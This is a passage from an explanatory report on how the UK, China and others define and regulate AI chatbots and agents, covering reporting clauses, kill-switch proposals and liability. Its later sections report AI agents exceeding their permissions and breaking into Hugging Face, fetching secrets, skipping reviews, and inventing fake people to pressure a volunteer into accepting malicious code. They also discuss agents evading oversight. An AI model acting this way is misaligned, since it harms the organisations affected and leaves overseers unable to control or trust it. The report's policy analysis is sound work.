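Other duties concern the conversation itself. If a user shows signs of dependence, the company must remind them that they are talking to AI and tell them how long they have been talking after every two hours of continuous use. It must let users leave when they ask, and the chatbot may not try to keep them talking. The company may not offer minors virtual partners or family members. If a conversation suggests that someone's life is in danger, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. A system that only talks would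 be less safe in this case, because someone has to act on what the conversation reveals.

The Carnegie Endowment had noted that the draft rules might apply only to companion chatbots or to virtually all chatbots. The final rules exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and education where these involve no continuing emotional interaction. They can therefore cover a model when a company sells it as a virtual girlfriend but not when the same model answers questions about train times. They would not cover Air Canada's chatbot, and probably would not cover a 14-minute argument about UK policy.

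The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about 30,000 US dollars), even when someone has been harmed. The authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which would worry a large company much more.

### The UK's powers over illegal content

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 makes internet companies protect users from illegal content, but Parliament designed it mainly around search engines and social networks. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), the Act covers a chatbot that searches the live web, because it counts as a search service. It generally does not cover one that answers only from its model and does not let users share content with one another. *Online Safety*, an update from the law firm Osborne Clarke, notes an exception for chatbots that generate pornography.

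This means the Act covers B, the chatbot that searches, but not A, although both can show a reader the same illegal text. The distinction has little to do with how dangerous either chatbot is. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) called this an "uneven application" of the Act to chatbots.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers close the gap through regulations, which Parliament must approve. The regulations can require AI services to deal with illegal AI-generated content, and with people's use of the services to commit or help commit "priority offences", which are serious crimes listed in the Online Safety Act. Ministers had not yet made any when the House of Commons Library published *AI Safety* in October 2026. The law firm Wiggin reports that the Act also makes it a crime to create or supply a chatbot that produces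 certain prohibited content.

The government's concern about priority offences includes users who want the harm to happen, such as someone who asks a chatbot to help with a fraud. That person's freedom to reject the answer doesn't protect anyone, because they want to use it.

### What a definition based on action leaves out

A chatbot can cause harm only through what a person believes or chooses, while an agent can also cause harm directly. The developer of the coding agent, E, can prevent some of that direct harm by removing its permission to delete live data. A chatbot has no equivalent setting, because its product is the text that might mislead someone.

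Agents can do harm through people as well. Approval is a weaker safeguard when the system that needs it also supplies the information on which the person decides. When the travel assistant, D, asks for approval to pay, the model may have written the reasons given in the request. Thirty plausible claims in favour of an expensive hotel could make the user's approval a very weak check. The agent that pressured a software maintainer in July also needed consent, and failed because the maintainer refused.

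A definition of agentic AI that requires effects outside the conversation excludes A whatever A says and whoever is reading. That is right for a definition of agents, since counting persuasion as action would turn every chatbot into one. It becomes a problem only if lawmakers use "agentic" to mean "dangerous" and write safety rules for nothing else. The rules on conversation leave gaps of their own:

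| Case | Definition based on action | China's rules | Regulations under the UK powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A companion makes a lonely user dependent on it | No | Yes | Not unless it involves illegal content or a priority offence |
| A chatbot helps someone plan a fraud | No | Not if it only answers questions | They could cover it |
| An airline's chatbot gives the wrong refund rule | No | No: customer service | No |
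| A chatbot argues for a policy with false claims | No | Probably not: no continuing emotional interaction | Not if the claims are legal |
| A coding agent deletes a live database by mistake | Yes | No: work assistant | No |

Ordinary law dealt with the refund because Moffatt could show a wrong statement and a financial loss. Political persuasion is harder for the law to address, since a voter who has changed their mind has no financial loss to claim. A ban on false claims would require officials to judge political arguments. In Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, a science foundation's page about the research, the researchers suggest that labs and regulators could act on the finding about speed and length.

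A limit on either would not require anyone to judge what a chatbot writes, but it would also slow down everyone who wanted a recipe or help with a spreadsheet. The slowed models were still as persuasive as coached champions, and a campaign could run thousands of them at once.

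## What the UK government and MPs propose to do about agents

At the start of December 2026, the UK had no law written for AI agents, though Parliament was close to passing a clause about them. A year earlier, the government had wanted regulators to deal with most AI at the "point of use", such as in a bank or hospital. The comprehensive AI bill promised under the previous prime minister, Keir Starmer, never appeared, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

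Regulating AI where people use it is difficult when an agent can leave that setting. In July OpenAI was using its agents in a test on its own servers, but the damage occurred at Hugging Face. It is hard to say which sector's regulator should have been watching. The head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, had already warned about "autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control", according to the House of Lords Library.

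### Money and advice

In September 2026 Narayan announced £115 million for two programmes, one of them an agentic AI incident response capability. A team responding to an incident would first have to find out whose agent was involved. OpenAI took a week to recognise its own agents in July. The team would then need somebody who could stop the agents, and the company running them might be in another country. The Budget has since added £500 million for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

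In the spring, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to start with small pilots of agents and to settle beforehand who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* summarises this guidance, under which an agent is not ready to deploy if the organisation cannot "understand, monitor or contain" its actions. In August the NCSC added that organisations should work out how much autonomy a job needs and keep logs that tie each action to a particular system or user, as CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports.

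For the coding agent, E, this would mean a trial on a copy of the live system, its own account so that the log shows which changes it made, and someone on duty who can stop it. An organisation can take these precautions with any software that acts, so the advice does not depend on a precise definition of an agent. But it is only advice, so a company that leaves E running overnight to save money does not break the law merely by ignoring it.

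### The clause about agents

The government put its first legislation on agents into an existing bill. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill amends the 2018 regulations on the security of essential services, as the government's *Summary of the Bill* explains. It toughens the rules for services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. These organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Lord Birt, who wants a single cyber regulator, thinks the bill is too narrow because it covers only 12 sectors, according to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*.

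Some MPs had tried to bring AI into the bill before the summer's incidents. In February they considered amendments, reproduced in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*, on incidents involving "autonomous or adaptive systems based on machine learning". An organisation reporting an incident would have to describe any such system and its part in what happened. If a system was materially involved, the national team that receives incident reports would have to pass technical information to AISI within 72 hours. This wording requires no definition of an agent. It covers E, but could also cover a spam filter that let an attacker's email through. The breadth would do little harm, because an organisation already writing a report would only have to add a few lines.

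The government's own amendment followed the incidents. In October Narayan told a press conference that it was "likely, if not inevitable" that AI agents would breach the country's cyber defences. He expected the bill to gain rules on reporting and disclosing AI incidents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. The government tabled its amendment on 19 October. It aims to find out how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The government plans to consult industry and set the details later through secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers in an Act.

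The Lords added agents to the bill, and MPs debated it in late November. In the opinion piece *Cyber security*, Jack Miller explains that the new clause lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. Miller works for HelmGuard, a security company that could benefit from stricter rules, but his criticisms of the wording are good.

If "AI agent" has its everyday meaning, the clause would cover the travel assistant (D) and E, but not the plain chatbot (A) or the reminder script (C). The searching chatbot (B) is again doubtful. "AI agent" is a better term than "agentic AI", which the OECD reserves for groups of agents and which could therefore exclude E.

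"Loss of oversight or control" is harder to apply. Miller objects that "you can't lose oversight you never had". Suppose an engineer starts E and goes home, and that evening it deletes a customer database. The company could argue that it lost neither oversight nor control, since nobody had planned to watch the agent and anyone could have logged in and stopped it. A regulator could answer that an agent doing something its operator never intended is by definition out of control. The regulator's reading would cover the break-in at Hugging Face and most other serious mistakes by agents. Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover. According to Miller, the minister said he might have to write to her.

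If an agent carries out an attack as a criminal directs, there is no loss of control on either reading. In November an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) forced services offline, and the Prime Minister said its speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. If the tools did what the attackers wanted, the clause would not apply. Other rules would have to cover such attacks, but the bill's general duty to report attacks does not yet extend to government services.

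The clause also applies only after an incident has happened. When HelmGuard began monitoring its own agents, it found them changing colleagues' code, skipping required reviews and bringing in unapproved outside software. One tried to fetch secrets from live systems and failed only because the company's defences stopped it. These actions came 50 to 100 steps into a task, where a person checking the finished work would be unlikely to see them. Miller writes that reporting a near miss like this would be voluntary under the bill.

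The most useful warnings before July were near misses. OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another notes on an internal server since May, and a report about them might have prompted somebody outside the company to ask why the tests were continuing. One argument for leaving near misses out is that agents constantly try things that fail, and a duty to report every one would produce more reports than anybody could read. A duty limited to cases in which an agent tried to get past a security control would have covered some of the near misses before July without covering every failed command.

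### Reaching companies abroad

The rules for essential services apply to organisations that people in Britain depend on, but most companies building the most capable agents are American. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets the new clause as giving the government power over AI companies anywhere in the world, with "very broad discretion" to inspect them and test their platforms. Smith's article is critical, but the problem calls for this reach, because if the power stopped at the border, the government could question a British shop about an agent's behaviour but not the foreign company that trained it.

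The UK may still find it difficult to use a legal power to inspect a foreign company if that company's own government objects. In September President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American laboratories had tested them, TechRadar reports. Narayan said the UK had since worked with the White House to keep AISI's pre-release access to models.

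Ministers had also asked for broad powers over chatbots. In March Lord Hanson told peers that "there is no stable technological line that separates one category of chatbot from another", as de Wolfe reports in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*. He wanted flexibility because the technology changes quickly. Baroness Kidron, who campaigns for online safety, replied that the government's amendment "creates powers, but offers no promise of protection". Both points apply to agents. A detailed definition written in 2026 could be out of date by 2028, but until ministers make regulations, a company cannot know exactly what it has to do.

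The bill was still not law on 1 December. Downing Street promised to pass it and to table another amendment that would commit the government to reviewing whether its own services should come under the new rules.

### Defining a system by the damage it could do

Other proposals focus on the harm AI could cause. In May the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the same bill that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems posing a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* explains that data centres would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. They could challenge a shutdown in the High Court. After an incident, they would have to reduce the risk and add monitoring before restarting. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’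 with national security* reports that the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones later proposed similar powers in the Lords, calling them a "vital safety net".

The government rejected the proposed shutdown power. Such a power is easier to justify than to use. British ministers could switch off a data centre in Slough, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's systems, and an agent on a foreign server would keep running. A data centre also runs a lot of other software, possibly including a hospital's, so a minister would need to be very sure before ordering a shutdown.

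Sobel went further in September with the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, a private member's bill, which an MP can introduce without the government's support. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter rules, drafted it. The bill would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, and let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources that could contribute to building it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers any AI system that "can cause serious damage" to the country's security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities" in their work.

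This definition does not mention agents, software tools or intelligence. A system could meet it by acting directly or by persuading officials to act for it, so the ban would cover a sufficiently manipulative chatbot. That is an advantage over a definition based on action, which leaves out everything a system achieves through people. This definition also avoids measuring machines against human intelligence, which would lead to arguments about which tests count.

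It omits nearly all the harm that agents have done so far. If E deletes a shop's orders, the shop may go bankrupt without affecting national security. Even the July agents, which defeated a company's technical controls, did not stop a public authority from doing its job.

The definition might also include systems that nobody would call superintelligent. An ordinary hacking program that disabled the emergency services would arguably make a human authority ineffective and seriously damage the country's security. The attack on the DWP probably does not meet the definition, because payments continued and there is no evidence that the attackers took personal data, but a worse attack with the same tools might.

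A ban also has to work before the damage happens. The word "can" means that a regulator must judge what a system is able to do, perhaps before it is finished. Testers already find this difficult with existing models, and a developer may not know. The powers over precursors are meant to address this, but they move the problem to an earlier stage, because the chips and data that could help to build a superintelligence also help to build a travel assistant.

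The three approaches give different answers for the test systems:

| System | February amendments: machine-learning systems in an incident | October clause: loss of control of an agent | Sobel's bill: superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Chatbot, training alone | Probably | No: not an agent | Only if it could talk authorities out of doing their jobs |
| (B) Chatbot that searches | Probably | Doubtful | As for A |
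| (C) Reminder script | Possibly: a model writes the message | No: not an agent | No |
| (D) Travel assistant | Yes | Yes, if a loss of control causes an incident | No |
| (E) Coding agent | Yes | Yes, if a loss of control causes an incident | Probably not with today's abilities |

Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill, and the government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Private members' bills like this one rarely become law without government support. Parliament had listed it for its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, on Friday 13 November.

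MPs probably did not debate it that day. Five days later, a local newspaper published *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026), about a Plaid Cymru MP. The word "first" would be odd if MPs had just debated a ban on the most advanced AI. The headline is weak evidence, though, because MPs had already discussed AI safety in Westminster Hall the previous December.

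### Who answers when an agent acts

People harmed by an agent can seek compensation under existing law. On 7 July 2026, a few days before the Hugging Face break-in, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on liability for AI harms. The Taskforce is a group of legal experts that clarifies how English law applies to new technology. Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, chairs it, and the Ministry of Justice supports it, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026).

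The statement covers only unintended harm, and only under private law, in which one person or company sues another. The Taskforce concluded that existing law can largely deal with such harm without special rules for AI. Victims can rely on contract, negligence, product liability, misrepresentation or defamation, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The statement does not bind courts, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out, though judges may well find it persuasive.

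In its draft, the Taskforce defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous". CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains that this means the output is hard to predict from the input, the reasoning is opaque, and the user has limited control over the output. By this definition, even A is autonomous. Regulators who write about agents usually use "autonomous" to mean that a system works without supervision, but unpredictability matters more for a court deciding on liability, because it affects whether a company could have foreseen the harm and what it could have done to prevent it.

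Suppose a web design firm uses E to maintain a shop's website, and E deletes the shop's orders. E is an actor in the causal sense, because the command it chose did the damage. But software is not a legal person, so the shop cannot sue it. The shop would first rely on its contract with the firm, which probably promises reasonable care. It might also sue the firm for negligence. The court would then ask what a careful firm would have done, and the NCSC's advice on monitoring and limited access would probably help it decide.

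The firm might reply that the agent, E, made its own decision. In English law, a deliberate act by another person can sometimes break the link between somebody's carelessness and the harm that follows. This argument looks weak because E is not a person and the firm gave E its permissions. The firm would also struggle to claim that the mistake was unforeseeable, because newspapers had run stories all summer about agents exceeding their instructions. If the fault lay in the model, the firm could try to recover its losses from the model's supplier, but the supply contract may limit that.

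The Taskforce also discusses vicarious liability, under which an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit at work. The CMA compares agents to employees when advising businesses, but the comparison fits private law less well because vicarious liability normally requires a person who has committed a wrong. Non-delegable duties may be more useful. An organisation with such a duty remains responsible even if it hands the work to somebody else, so handing it to software should make no difference. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the Taskforce examined these duties more fully in the final version of its statement. 5RB's *Liability for AI harms legal statement published* reports that the statement also considers whether somebody could be negligent for not using AI.

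Some conduct by agents has no obvious equivalent in existing law. In AISI's July tests, an agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. A claim for deceit normally requires that somebody knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true, and AISI's staff did not know what the agent was writing. If the volunteer had accepted the code and somebody had lost money, negligence would have been the more promising claim. But the volunteer refused, and private law offers little to someone who has suffered no loss, so near misses are largely outside both the bill and the law of compensation.

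These principles support the ICO's view that an organisation is responsible for its agents under data protection law. They also explain why some experts dislike the phrase "rogue AI". Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable called it "a dangerous way of deflecting blame", according to TechRadar. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

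### The ability to step in

On 30 November Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, made up of the MPs who chair select committees. He read from a letter in which AISI said it believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. AISI also warned in the letter that present safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

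Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies, which the UK will chair in 2027, to agree on four guardrails. Three concern openness about risks, checks by independent experts, and public benefit. The other is that AI does what people want, and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* describes this guardrail as users being able to "tell it when it has gone wrong", which would be a much weaker requirement, because anyone can type a complaint to an agent. To step in, a person must notice the problem and have a way to stop the agent that does not depend on its co-operation.

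Burnham's version requires people to pay attention and act quickly, but not to approve every action, which would make most agents useless. In the summer's incidents, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert, and AISI's staff noticed the problem late. Both organisations had a way to stop their agents, so a rule requiring only an off switch would have changed very little.

Ministers have less power to intervene than the companies do. The clause on agents would help ministers find out after an incident what went wrong, but they have rejected the shutdown powers that would let them act during one. Burnham hopes that a "Manchester Compact" on AI will get other governments to take the same approach, but he told the committee that the world could not wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027.
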